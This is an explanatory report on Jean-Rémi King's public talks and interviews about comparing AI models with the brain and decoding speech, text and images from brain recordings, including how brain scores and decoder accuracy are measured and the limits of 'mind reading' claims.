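# Jean-Rémi King's public talks and press interviews on AI and the brain

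## Who Jean-Rémi King is and what it means to decode a brain

Jean-Rémi King is a French neuroscientist who leads the Brain and AI team at Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR). He is on secondment from a research post with the CNRS, France's national research organisation, at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. His team studies whether AI systems trained on language, sound or images come to process them in ways that resemble the brain's. It also uses AI to decode brain recordings, which means working out from them what a person hears, sees or types. Journalists often call this "mind reading". King has been explaining both lines of work to scientists and the press since 2021. Much of what he says depends on what brain recording devices can detect and how researchers score the results.

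### From AI to neuroscience and back

King moved into neuroscience because AI seemed unpromising at the time. In a 2023 podcast, Wilson's *Deep learning algorithms, natural language processing, and the brain, with Jean-Rémi King*, he traced his interest in AI to programmable Lego robots and an internship in an AI lab around 2000. King's curriculum vitae lists a degree in psychology and AI from the University of Hertfordshire (2005–2008). He told Wilson that by the end of the degree, AI was not really working, and his professors advised him to find "something with a real future". He took two master's degrees, in Paris and London, and then a PhD in Paris (2010–2014) under neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache.

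As a doctoral student, King was already decoding the brains of healthy volunteers and of patients with disorders of consciousness, some of whom are awake after a coma but do not respond to anyone. A 2013 paper of his used brain responses to unexpected sounds to help detect consciousness in such patients, so the medical purpose he cites for his work at Meta predates his job there. In those years he saw machine learning only as a tool, "statistics on steroids", as he put it in a March 2025 interview, The Decoder's *Meta Neuroscientist King*. After deep learning took off around 2011 and 2012, he went back to asking whether brains and algorithms share general principles. From 2015 to 2018 he was a postdoctoral researcher at New York University, in the laboratory of David Poeppel, who studies language in the brain. He joined FAIR in 2018 and took up his CNRS post in 2019.

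King told Wilson he was surprised when Meta approached him. The lab won him over because it published its papers and released its code and models. He said it runs like an academic lab, where peer review determines what counts as good work, and that he works at the end furthest from any product.

King's account is good evidence of why he accepted the job, but he could only guess why the company wanted a neuroscientist. His best guess, in The Decoder, was that FAIR had hired mostly specialists in vision and language and wanted a wider mix, and that Yann LeCun, who founded the lab, and Joelle Pineau, one of its leaders, saw value in the old ties between neuroscience and AI. He added that "no one ever told me this directly". In *Mindreading with Jean Rémi-King*, an episode of the popular science show StarTalk, he said more bluntly that he did not know why Meta had hired him.

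Both people he named have since announced their departures, Pineau in April 2025 (Fortune, *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach*, 2025) and LeCun that November (Bloomberg, *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025). King appears to have stayed. His website describes him as detached to Meta AI and leading the team, as does the announcement of a talk he was to give in Montreal in March 2026. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) placed him at Meta AI in Paris in late November 2026. It identified him there as the author of a newly published study, which is weaker evidence than a staff list, but nothing suggests he has left.

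### What the machines record

King's team mostly records from outside the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the firing of neurons only indirectly. Active neurons use oxygen, the blood supply changes in response, and the scanner tracks that change. The scans show detail down to a few millimetres, but they are slow. King told StarTalk that a scanner takes about one snapshot every two seconds, and the blood response lags several seconds behind the neurons.

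fMRI is slow compared with the brain events King studies, and a single snapshot can cover several words. By his account, a written word activates the visual cortex within about 100 milliseconds, the brain has identified its letters by about 200, and its meaning spreads across many regions by about 400.

Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) are fast enough to separate those steps, since both can take a reading every millisecond. EEG measures electric fields with electrodes on the scalp, and MEG measures magnetic fields with a helmet of sensors. Neither can detect a single neuron, because its field is too small. But many cells in the folded outer layer of the brain point the same way, so their fields add up to a detectable signal, whereas the fields of cells pointing in all directions cancel out.

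The skull dampens and smears the brain's electric signal, while magnetic fields pass through bone almost undistorted, so MEG gives a sharper picture than EEG. Its spatial resolution is still lower than fMRI's. The earth's magnetic field is several orders of magnitude stronger than the brain's, so the scanner needs a shielded room. Tom's Hardware's *Meta develops 'hat' for typing text by thinking* cites an estimate of $2 million for one device and notes that the device loses the signal when the wearer's head moves.

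Electrodes inside the skull avoid most of this. They record at millisecond speed from the tissue around them, but only where a surgeon has put them. Because nobody undergoes brain surgery just for an experiment, researchers rely on patients who need the electrodes anyway. Some people with severe epilepsy spend about a week in hospital with implants while doctors locate the source of their seizures. King's team asks such patients to listen to audiobooks during their stay. Other groups implant electrodes in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement, to help paralysed people communicate.

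When asked what he sees when he looks at a brain recording, King told StarTalk, "We just see a lot of noise." Researchers usually reduce the noise by averaging repeated recordings. If a volunteer sees the same picture a hundred times, averaging shrinks the random noise tenfold (it falls with the square root of the number of repeats) and preserves the response to the picture. This works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter can show the picture again, but it doesn't help with a thought that occurs only once.

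### Encoding and decoding

In *Séminaire DIC-ISC-CRIA*, the abstract for his Montreal talk, King (2026) describes his two methods. Encoding ("representation -> brain") predicts brain activity from a stimulus or from an AI model's internal response to it. Decoding ("brain -> representations") uses a recording of brain activity to infer what the person saw, heard or did.

The team builds both encoders and decoders. TRIBE, which ML Anthology's *King, Jean-Remi* lists among his 2026 papers, is an encoder because it predicts fMRI responses across the whole brain. Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* presented a second version in March 2026. Brain2Qwerty is a decoder that turns brain recordings of people typing into text. An encoder can predict brain responses accurately without being able to identify what a stranger is thinking, because someone has to give it the stimulus first.

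Bayes' rule ties the two together:

p(sentence | recording) ∝ p(recording | sentence) × p(sentence)

The left side is the probability of each possible sentence given the recording, which a decoder estimates. The first term on the right is an encoding model. The last term is the probability of the sentence before seeing the recording, which a language model can estimate from text alone. Not every decoder uses this formula explicitly, but many include the last term in some form. Dolan describes a component of Brain2Qwerty, trained on Spanish Wikipedia, that pushes the output towards plausible strings of letters. Fluent output from such a system is therefore poor evidence that it has extracted much from the brain, so the test is whether the output matches what the person typed.

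### The brain score

When King says that a language model resembles the brain, he is usually referring to a number called the brain score. He described the procedure to StarTalk. A volunteer in a scanner reads "once upon a time", one word after another, and the researchers record the brain activity for each word. They then run the same words through an AI model and record its activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce. In the small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, each layer produces 768 such numbers per word.

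Nobody knows in advance which activation should go with which spot in the brain, so the researchers fit a linear map, a set of weights that turns the activations into a prediction of the signal at one sensor or one small cube of brain tissue. Let X hold the activations, with a row for each word, and let y hold the measured signal. The fit picks the weights ŵ that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The left-hand term is the prediction error. The right-hand one, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without it, a map with 768 adjustable weights could match a short recording almost perfectly by fitting its noise. For the same reason the score comes only from data that played no part in the fit, here X′ and y′:

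brain score = corr(y′, X′ŵ)

Suppose the signal for four unseen words is 2, 4, 1 and 3, and the map predicts 1, 2, 2 and 3. The correlation is about 0.32, where 1 would be perfect and guessing averages 0. Researchers repeat this for every location and every volunteer and average the results.

Low scores in this field can still be meaningful. If only 1% of the variation in a recording comes from the brain's response to the words and the rest is noise, even a perfect model cannot exceed a correlation of 0.1. A low score may reflect a bad model or a bad recording, so comparing several models on the same recording is usually more informative than the raw score.

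The map is linear because a more flexible one could perform complex computations of its own and make almost any model look brain-like. A linear map can only reweight what the model has already computed. King stressed to StarTalk that his team does not train the models to resemble the brain. The models' own weights do stay fixed, but the team has to train the map between model and brain on brain data.

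A correlation between brain and model activity can have a trivial cause. Long words cover more of the screen, which changes the response of the visual cortex, and they may also change a model's activations, so the two can correlate even if neither response reflects the words' meaning. It is therefore important to compare the model with others, such as an untrained copy of the same network or a model that processes only images. A high score in such a comparison shows that the brain and the model share information, but not that they arrive at it by the same steps.

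### How to score a decoder

Decoding studies use several measures, and headlines tend to run them together.

The easiest is picking the right answer from a list. The system receives a few seconds of brain recording and ranks 1,000 candidate snippets of speech, one of which the person really heard. Random guessing ranks the right snippet first 0.1% of the time. A decoder that ranks it first for 60 of 200 recordings scores 30%, which is 300 times better than chance but still wrong in most cases. Some studies count an answer as correct if the right snippet is in the top ten, which raises chance to 1%. Under either scoring method, the list always includes the right answer, which it would not if a patient were trying to say something new.

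Character error rate is stricter, because the system has to write the text out. It is the number of characters one must change, add or remove to correct the output, divided by the length of the true text. If the true text is "the cat sat", which has eleven characters including spaces, and the decoder produces "the bat sa", one letter is wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 2/11, or 18%. Dolan gives the same figure for the best participant in the first Brain2Qwerty study. The average with MEG was 29%, or about three errors in a sentence of this length. With EEG it was 65%, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026), or about seven errors, which would leave few readers able to recover the sentence.

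Word accuracy makes the same output look much worse. Only "the" is right among the three words in "the bat sa", so a decoder that got 82% of the characters has a word accuracy of 33%. Reports also switch between accuracy and error rate. For the second version of Brain2Qwerty, The Next Web gives a word accuracy of 61%, and The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives the same result as a word error rate of 39%. Readers cannot compare a character rate from one study with a word rate from another without the underlying text.

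Researchers have no agreed measure of how accurate a reconstructed image is. King told StarTalk that a reconstruction might get every pixel wrong, because the colours are off and the object has shifted a little to the left, and still show a horse when the person was looking at a horse. That reconstruction would fail if scored by pixels but succeed if scored by content, so researchers in two studies can both report accurate reconstructions and mean different things by "accurate".

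### Perceived, produced, imagined

These numbers mean little without knowing what the person was doing in the scanner, a point King nearly always returns to when asked about mind reading. He told StarTalk that decoding has gone furthest with perception, because the researcher knows what was on the screen and can match it to the brain activity that followed. With 20 to 40 hours of recordings from one person looking at pictures, the reconstructions become surprisingly accurate.

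Researchers can use movement in a similar way. When someone types, researchers can use each keystroke to identify which letter the brain activity belongs to and when to look for it. Brain2Qwerty analyses the half-second around each key press. Such a system picks up activity closely tied to the act of typing, not whatever else the typist has in mind.

Imagination is harder to decode than perception. A researcher can ask a volunteer to picture an apple but cannot check what the volunteer pictured, or exactly when, and some people report seeing nothing. The brain signal is also weaker than in perception. King said that decoders of imagined content perform statistically better than chance, but that their reconstructions are "not very convincing" to look at.

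Paralysed patients do not fit neatly into this scheme. They cannot move, but the implants that let some of them communicate read the motor cortex while they try to speak or write. Dolan cites a man with a paralysed hand whose implant turned his attempted handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, with fewer than 6% of the characters wrong. This is much closer to typing than to daydreaming, because he was deliberately trying to write particular letters.

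King does not expect better algorithms alone to decode the rest. He told StarTalk that the limit is mainly the physics of the signal, which is extremely noisy even in machines that cost millions. Researchers can average out the noise when the same thing happens repeatedly, but the mind reading people worry about would require decoding a single thought at a single moment.

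## What he has told audiences about language models and the brain, 2021 to 2026

King's best-known claim about language models is that training them on text or speech makes their internal activity resemble the brain's, although nobody designed them for that. He has made this claim since 2021, usually with qualifications, and came to call the resemblance "partial convergence". Most of the evidence is brain scores.

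### From hypothesis to findings

In 2021, King still presented the convergence between neural networks and the brain as a hypothesis. In the abstract of a talk that year, *The convergence hypothesis*, he described comparing the brain with three kinds of network, built for images or sounds, for single words, and for sentences. The recordings came from 204 people in MEG, 589 in fMRI and 176 patients with implanted electrodes. Each kind of network matched different brain regions at different moments, but "only specific subsets of these algorithms" became more brain-like during training. That November, he announced another paper in a post that he still shows on his website, writing that the brain, unlike language models, makes long-range predictions at several levels.

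In 2022, he spoke to a machine-learning audience in *Does the brain run on deep learning?*, a Towards Data Science podcast episode with chapters on signal quality, scaling and the overlaps between brains and AI. He gave his fullest account a year later, when he went through three of his team's studies with Wilson.

In one study, on speech, the team wanted a model that learned in conditions closer to a child's, because text models start from ready-made words and need enormous amounts of text. They trained Wav2Vec 2.0, a network that takes in raw sound, on 600 hours of audio, which King estimated was very roughly a year of human exposure. The network learns to predict missing stretches of sound, and it learns which features of the sound are worth predicting. The team compared it with fMRI recordings of more than 400 people listening to stories. The network's early layers best matched the primary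 auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex. Its deeper layers matched areas progressively further away, out to the temporal pole and the prefrontal cortex. King said he was "instantly shocked" by how orderly the map was.

The second study was about why some language models match the brain better than others. Models available online differ in architecture, training data and training task at once, so nobody could tell which difference mattered. Charlotte Caucheteux, King's doctoral student, trained many networks herself, varying their depth, width and number of attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. She then computed each network's brain score using fMRI recordings from about 100 people and MEG recordings from a similar number, all reading unrelated sentences. How well the networks predicted words accounted for most of the variation in their scores. The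 architectural features had statistically significant but small effects. King told Wilson that a separate group, including Martin Schrimpf and Ev Fedorenko, released a similar finding in the same week.

The agreement between two groups is good evidence, but a third group disagreed. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) reports that training consistently raised brain scores, but that perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, did not predict those scores well. The LSTM, an older type of network, also beat GPT-2 in most of the brain's language areas. The evidence that training helps therefore looks solid, but it is less certain that word prediction is the main reason and architecture a minor one.

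Wilson raised a result from Schrimpf's group, that language models explain nearly 100% of the explainable part of the brain's response to language, and King said his own team did not get it. Schrimpf's group had used only the 10% of brain locations with the best signal, and had estimated the maximum possible score by extrapolating to a larger group of volunteers. King considers that maximum so sensitive to the researchers' choices that he tells students to ignore it until the very end and to report raw scores.

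### Predicting further ahead

The third study examined the difference he had announced in 2021. GPT-2 is trained to predict only the next word, and the team suspected that people anticipate further ahead. They took GPT-2's activations for the word a person was hearing, added its activations for a later word in the story, and checked whether the brain score rose. The score did rise, with the largest gain for words about eight to ten ahead. The best range was shorter near the auditory cortex and longer in the prefrontal cortex.

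This is weaker evidence of prediction than it may appear, because the procedure feeds in words that the listener has not heard yet, and those words share a topic with earlier ones. Part of the gain could come from topic information that the listener already had but GPT-2's activations lacked. The team also trained a version of GPT-2 to predict both the next word and an internal representation of what would come about seven words later. That version avoids the problem because it uses only the words so far, and it resembled the brain more than ordinary GPT-2 did. King still thought this test was less conclusive than the first, because it relied on "deep learning magic".

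### Poeppel's criticism

King told Wilson, unprompted, that David Poeppel, his former supervisor in New York, sometimes complains that the approach is too technical and leaves out the ideas. By King's account, Poeppel's objection is that researchers take a model with billions of parameters, run a huge regression and understand nothing of what is inside.

King replied that the model may be complicated but its goal is simple. The speech network has to learn to predict and what to predict. He argued that this goal alone leads it to develop a hierarchy of representations that corresponds to the brain's.

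The reply answers half of the criticism. Describing the network's goal briefly does make the explanation simpler, but it doesn't show what the network computes to reach that goal, or whether the brain computes the same thing. King conceded much of this in his March 2025 interview with The Decoder, where he said it remains unclear why minimising prediction errors produces intelligent representations. Something else he told Wilson also shows that the goal cannot be the whole explanation, even for the speech network.

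### The untrained network

An untrained speech network, with random weights, reaches at least 70% of the best model's score. King first assumed there was a mistake in the analysis, then found that other researchers had reported similar results without emphasizing them. The untrained network also shows a weaker version of the orderly map. He guessed that sound has a structure in time and that the network's first layers preserve it whatever their weights, but he said he did not know why random networks work so well.

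If an untrained network reaches 70% of the best score, training can account for at most the remaining 30%. Convergence, in King's sense, happens during training, so it must fall within that 30%.

Feghhi, Hadidi and Song made a similar point about text models in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). On the dataset they examined, untrained models predicted nothing about brain activity beyond what two trivial features predicted, a sentence's length and its position in the passage. Those two features, together with static word embeddings (one fixed list of numbers per word, whatever the context), also explained most of the score of trained models, leaving only a small amount for word senses and sentence structure to explain. Their result is for one dataset and does not explain King's speech result, but it means that a high score alone is weak evidence that a model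 processes language as people do.

The summary of a webinar King gave with his colleagues Toneva and Goldstein, in *LLMs and Human Language Processing*, acknowledges that "purely low-level features can drive part of these alignments" between language models and the brain. In a newer experiment, reported in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, to remove its resemblance to the brain. Its match to brain recordings of people reading *Harry Potter* fell significantly, with no significant change in its language modelling ability. This suggests that skill at predicting words does not guarantee a brain-like model, though ordinary training may still improve both together, since separating them took deliberate tuning.

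### Thirteen thousand words a day

Wilson asked whether this means the brain learns by predicting the next word. King said he very much doubted it, because people don't encounter enough words.

King estimated that people are exposed to about 13,000 words a day on average, or 4.7 million a year. He equated that with 50 books, which implies about 95,000 words per book. With a wide margin, he allowed 500 books for a person to learn a language, which is ten years of exposure, or about 47 million words. At 150 words a minute, the 600 hours of talk in the speech experiment come to 5.4 million words, close to his yearly figure. He said GPT models train on "hundreds of millions of books", though he noted that outsiders did not have the exact numbers.

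That figure was too high for GPT-3, the GPT model whose training numbers are best known. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on 300 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 2.4 million books by King's measure. Later models came much closer. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 120 million books. In 2025 King told StarTalk that a large language model needs "trillions of words", and each trillion is 10.5 million books. His argument holds with any of these numbers, since even GPT-3 was trained on almost 5,000 times as much text as his generous allowance for a person.

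He has also been imprecise about how many words children learn language from. He told The Decoder that "just a few million words" can be enough, and repeated the figure in 2026. At the daily rate he himself gives, a child hears that many in about a year and has heard about 19 million by age four. Again, this hardly matters, because the gap between children and language models is so large.

The gap shows that today's networks, which learn by predicting the next word, need far more language than a child does, but the reason is more debatable. The cause could be the prediction task, the architecture, or the lack of whatever evolution has built into the human brain. King has a "strong conviction" that the task is wrong. He compared it to teaching a child to cycle by watching only the ground in front of the wheel, which may eventually work but is a poor way to learn to cross a city. He thinks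 models should predict the next idea as well as the next word. But he also told Wilson that the missing piece might be an architecture, and that linguists such as Noam Chomsky were right to ask what people are born with. He thinks language models have refuted the old argument that exposure alone could never teach grammar, although they needed more text than any child will ever hear.

King is inclined to doubt that seeing and touching things makes up for some of the text children lack. He pointed out to The Decoder that people blind from birth reason as well as anyone else. He thinks language can develop largely independently of the other senses, though he called this a personal opinion.

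### Does the match improve with size?

King continued to qualify his claims in his talks as language models became famous. In *The languages of brains and machines*, for the Society for the Neurobiology of Language in Marseille, King (2023) promised "similarities and differences". In December 2024, King (2024) wrote in *AI and Neuroscience* of a "partial convergence" across images, sounds and texts that AI researchers and neuroscientists had largely not expected.

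In March 2025 King told The Decoder that, as a rule of thumb, larger models are more brain-like, but only because they are usually better at their task. A large model with poor training, he said, does not resemble the brain. He added that some excellent models match the brain badly and some poor ones match it well. He went further in a StarTalk episode released on 22 August 2025, saying that with "the very best model, the largest model", the similarity "tends to break down".

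The two statements are compatible if the match between models and the brain improves with model size up to a point and then levels off or falls. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) partly supports this pattern. It reports that models with 3 billion parameters match the brain as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 billion do clearly worse. However, King described a decline, not a plateau, and he did not tell StarTalk which model or study he had in mind.

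The rise with model size may itself be partly an artefact, because larger models produce more numbers per word, giving the linear map more values from which to predict brain activity. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites several studies in which the match grows with model size. It also cites one that compared each trained model with an untrained copy of the same dimensions, and in that comparison the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. King's rule of thumb is reasonable for small and medium-sized models, but it gives no reason to expect the largest ones to be the most brain-like.

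King qualifies his claims less in formal abstracts than in interviews. In the abstract for *In Search of the Neural Code of Language*, a talk at a symposium in Paris, he wrote that as language models improve, their activations "increasingly mirror cortical activity". The abstract leaves out the exception he had described on StarTalk less than six weeks before the talk, which the Collège de France programme (2025) dates to 1 October 2025.

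### Scaling, reasoning and hype

In The Decoder, King also said that after ChatGPT, many people believed bigger models and more data would be enough to advance AI, but that it had since become "obvious that scaling alone isn't sufficient". He argued that performance was improving with size, but not at a "reasonable or sustainable" pace, and that something fundamental must be missing because children learn from a tiny fraction of the data.

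King's argument about pace has held up poorly, and anyone who concluded from the interview that progress was about to stall was wrong. By late 2026 AI systems had proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades, and they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These results don't refute his literal claim, which was about scale alone, because developers also trained models to reason step by step before answering. In the same interview he called that work "really exciting", though he said he was no expert, and he was particularly interested in whether models reason better in words or in abstract internal representations. He expected another leap on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 architecture behind today's language models, but said of this forecast that "there's no data behind it".

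None of this weakens the argument about efficiency, because proving a theorem after being trained on trillions of words doesn't show that a system could learn English from 50 million.

When a StarTalk host suggested that humans had created something more brilliant than themselves, King replied that AI was "really limited in many ways today in spite of the hype". Later in the episode he called its architectures or training principles "really, really mediocre" because they need so much more data than a child. The first remark is out of date as a verdict on what AI can do, but the second, which was about how AI learns, still holds.

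In *Language* (2025), presented at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference in August 2025, King, Evanson and colleagues extended the comparison between language models and the brain to how young children acquire language. They also described a "dynamic neural code", which lets the brain hold several words at once without losing their order or structure. In the abstract for his Montreal seminar on 19 March 2026, *Language* (2026), King specified children between 2 and 12. Recordings at different ages could show how the brain's representations develop, which comparisons with adults cannot.

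### TRIBE v2

A week after the Montreal date, Meta announced TRIBE v2, a new version of the fMRI encoder from King's team. The model takes video, sound and text as input. In an interview for IBM's *The brain in the machine*, King called AI "a paradigm shift in science in general, but in neuroscience in particular". He used stronger language here than he did about convergence, and he was describing a different achievement.

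TRIBE v2 feeds the activations of existing AI models into another network, which uses them to predict brain activity. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) used more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. The main training set contained about 450 hours from only 25 of them. The researchers used the other 695 to test whether the model works on people outside that set. In the dataset with the cleanest signal, the model's predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the correlation for the median volunteer's own recording. With up to an hour of extra data from a new person, it predicted that person's responses two to four times better than a linear model built from scratch. It also located the areas that respond to faces, places, bodies and written words.

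These predictions are impressive, but they add little to the case for convergence, which depends on a linear map between model and brain. TRIBE v2 uses a powerful nonlinear map that learns from brain data, and d'Ascoli and colleagues present its advantage over linear models as a strength.

Meta AI called the model "a digital twin of human neural activity" that lets researchers test theories without human subjects. The paper is more careful, noting that TRIBE v2 inherits the slowness of fMRI, leaves out touch, smell and balance, and treats the brain as a passive observer. Strawa (2026) later found a more basic gap in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, which tested the model with the patterns and tones that neuroscientists use to map the senses. In a real brain, each side of the early visual cortex responds to the opposite half of the visual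 field, and neighbouring parts of the auditory cortex prefer neighbouring pitches. TRIBE v2 predicted neither arrangement. Strawa had expected the visual failure, since the model averages its video features over the whole picture, but that does not explain the auditory one. The model did well on motion, with 22% of the most motion-sensitive points falling in the correct area, which covers 0.42% of the cortex. Researchers can therefore use the model to study how the brain responds to the contents of a scene, but not to their location.

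Other neuroscientists made the same complaint as Poeppel in the IBM article. Konrad Kording warned against confusing prediction with understanding. Karl Friston said that large generative models "cannot advance our understanding of the brain", because understanding means explaining. Friston's claim is too strong, since researchers can use a model that predicts well to find experiments worth running, and King and his colleagues accept that people must still check its predictions in a scanner. So far, though, the simulated experiments d'Ascoli and colleagues report have mostly reproduced what neuroscientists already knew.

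## Speech and image decoding and the first "mind-reading" headlines, 2022 to 2023

On 31 August 2022, Meta announced that King's team had built a system that could often identify what a person was listening to from three seconds of brain recording. In October 2023, Meta announced another system for decoding pictures people were looking at. Both systems decoded perception, and King made this clear in interviews about the speech study, but some coverage described machines that could read thoughts.

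### Matching brain recordings to speech

The speech study, *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings* (Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022), combined existing recordings from four public datasets, two from MEG and two from EEG, in which 169 healthy volunteers listened to speech. Some heard Dutch sentences and lists of shuffled words. Others heard English short stories, extracts from *The Old Man and the Sea* or a chapter of *Alice in Wonderland*.

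The team first trained a network to predict the sound itself from the brain signal. This worked badly, because the predictions showed that someone was speaking but barely distinguished one phrase from another. So they changed the task to picking the right clip from a list. Wav2Vec 2.0, the speech network King had also compared with the brain, turned each three-second clip into a grid of numbers, Y. A second network, with one layer specific to each volunteer, turned the brain recording into a grid of the same size, Z. The estimated probability that clip j is the right one is

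p(j) = exp⟨Z, Yⱼ⟩ / Σₖ exp⟨Z, Yₖ⟩

Here ⟨Z, Yⱼ⟩ multiplies the two grids number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator sums over every clip on the list. If three clips score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the brain network to reduce −log p for the clip the person heard, which is 0.41 if that was the first clip and 2.41 if it was the last. Because the probabilities add up to 100%, the system cannot reject every clip, even when the recording is pure noise.

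On the English stories, the new task raised the share of recordings with the right clip in the top ten from 12% to 55%. Using Wav2Vec's numbers in place of a plain description of the sound raised it to 71%. These figures come from the revised version, which Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding speech perception from non-invasive brain recordings*, published in a journal with 175 volunteers. Its results by device were:

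| What people heard | Device | Volunteers | Clips on the list | Right clip first | Right clip in top ten | Top ten by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English stories | MEG | 27 | 1,363 | 41.3% | 70.7% | 0.7% |
| Dutch sentences and word lists | MEG | 96 | 1,270 | 36.8% | 67.5% | 0.8% |
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | EEG | 19 | 1,842 | 5.0% | 17.7% | 0.5% |
| *Alice in Wonderland* | EEG | 33 | 190 | 5.2% | 25.7% | 5.3% |

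The best MEG figures in the 2022 version were slightly higher, at 44% for the first choice and 72.5% for the top ten. With EEG, the decoder did more than 30 times better than chance for the Hemingway and only five times better for *Alice*, where accuracy was higher but the list of options was very short.

The MEG datasets were also larger, which could have explained their advantage. To check, Défossez and colleagues cut three of the datasets to the same number of volunteers, number of sensors and recording time per person. Top-ten accuracy with MEG fell to about 30%, still far above EEG. The volunteers had listened to different material, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the team's later *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* also found MEG easier to decode. This is a drawback for patients because hospitals are much more likely to have EEG.

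The supplement to *Decoding speech perception from non-invasive brain recordings* shows that the MEG and EEG decoders also differed in how well they handled words absent from training. The MEG decoder had learned something general about speech, and it put the right word in its top ten 62 to 64% of the time for new words, compared with 70 to 73% for familiar ones. The EEG decoder depended heavily on familiar words, and its accuracy dropped from about 34% for those to about 9% for new ones.

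### The TIME interview

Two days after the announcement, TIME published an interview with King under the headline *Meta Is Building AI That Reads Brainwaves. The Reality, So Far, Is Messy* (McCluskey, 2022). King's answers supported the second half of the headline.

He said the two main difficulties were that the signals are extremely noisy and that researchers know little about how the brain represents language, so even a perfectly clear signal would be hard to translate into words. His team had used an AI system to address both problems, and it learned on its own how to match brain activity to speech.

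This approach can produce a useful decoder without explaining much about the brain. Défossez and colleagues did examine what their system relied on, and found that the words and meaning of a phrase predicted the system's successes better than the individual speech sounds did. They acknowledged that they still did not know how the brain organises this information.

King also told TIME that the study covered only perception, whereas patients need a bedside device that decodes what they want to say. He said colleagues and reviewers were mainly asking how it was useful to decode "something that we know people heard". He called the study a proof of principle that the recordings might contain richer information than people had thought.

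Two outside researchers described the decoder's limits in Science News' *An AI can decode speech from brain activity with surprising accuracy*. Giovanni Di Liberto, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, thought the MEG performance "very good" but said of its practical use, "What can we do with it? Nothing. Absolutely nothing." The machines are too big and expensive, and patients don't need help with passive listening. Jonathan Brennan, a linguist at the University of Michigan, objected that the system only worked because the researchers gave it a finite list of answers, while language is infinite. Both men had co-written the studies behind the two EEG datasets. King agreed in the same article that decoding speech production was "quite a long way away".

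The obstacle he stressed most to TIME was muscle activity. When healthy volunteers try to communicate, they move their faces, and the sensors pick up those movements very easily. A decoder could then score well by reading muscle activity, but it would be useless to someone who cannot move those muscles. The 2022 paper presents the same weakness as a safeguard, because people could clench their teeth or blink to spoil a recording made without their consent. But if researchers learn to filter out muscle activity well enough to decode attempted speech, clenching one's teeth will offer less protection.

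At the end of the interview, King stressed that the research was "not directed top-down by Meta and is not designed for products". Two days earlier, he had suggested in an announcement he signed, Meta AI's *Using AI to decode speech from brain activity* (2022), that such work might eventually enable "new ways of interacting with computers". The statements are compatible, since a lab can do research without a product in mind and still hope that one will follow, but readers had some reason to wonder about Meta's commercial interest.

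King's message had barely changed by November 2023, when he discussed the journal version with Medical Xpress. In Fadelli (2023), *Meta AI develops a non-invasive method to decode speech from brain activity*, he said there was "a long road before a practical application" and that the major next step was decoding the speech people produce. He was less careful about the results, saying "in most cases, we can retrieve what the participants hear". Even on the best MEG dataset, the system's first choice was right only 41% of the time. His claim is true for MEG if the right answer can be either of the system's top two choices, but it is false for EEG even if the right answer can be any of the top ten.

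### Drawing what people see

In *Brain decoding* (2023), Benchetrit, Banville and King applied a similar method to vision. They used public MEG recordings of four people who had looked at 22,448 different pictures, for half a second each, over 12 sessions. In their system, a pretrained image model turns each picture into a set of numbers, and a brain module learns to predict those numbers from the MEG signal. An image generator then draws a picture from the predictions.

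The team tested retrieval, in which the system chooses a picture from a list and does not need the generator. With 200 pictures, all of different kinds of object, the right one was in the top five about 70% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. With 2,400 pictures, twelve of each kind, the figure was about 13%, against 0.2% by chance. The 13% is well above chance but does not show that the system could recognise a particular picture, because a system that always recognised the kind of object but could not tell the twelve pictures apart would reach 5/12, or 42%.

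Reconstruction is harder, because the system has no list to choose from. Many of the generated pictures showed the right kind of object, but most got its position and colour wrong. In one test, the researchers used an image model to check whether each reconstruction was closer to the true picture than to a different one. Guessing would score 50%. The reconstructions scored 81% when the researchers averaged the predictions over all 12 viewings and all four people, but only 70% without averaging. A similar system using a separate fMRI dataset scored 92% and preserved more of the colours and layout, which suggests that the MEG signal, not the generator, limited the results.

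A good-looking picture is poor evidence of good decoding, because the generator can draw a convincing object from very little information about the brain. Benchetrit and colleagues acknowledge that such pictures may be partly "hallucinated". In the caption of their main figure, they describe the examples as "handpicked", but they also show a selection of the best, middling and worst results.

MEG's advantage over fMRI was its timing. When the team used short slices of the recording, retrieval was most accurate roughly a quarter of a second after a picture appeared, and it peaked again after the picture vanished. Neuroscientists could use this timing information to study how the brain's response to a picture develops, even if the reconstructions are poor.

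### From seeing to thinking

Some coverage was unclear about whether the volunteers had been speaking or listening in the scanner. SiliconANGLE's *Meta AI researchers develop ways to read speech from people's brains* (2022) opened by describing what happens in the brain when people speak, although the volunteers had only listened. Smithsonian Magazine's *By Reading Brainwaves, an A.I. Aims to Predict What Words People Listened* was more accurate.

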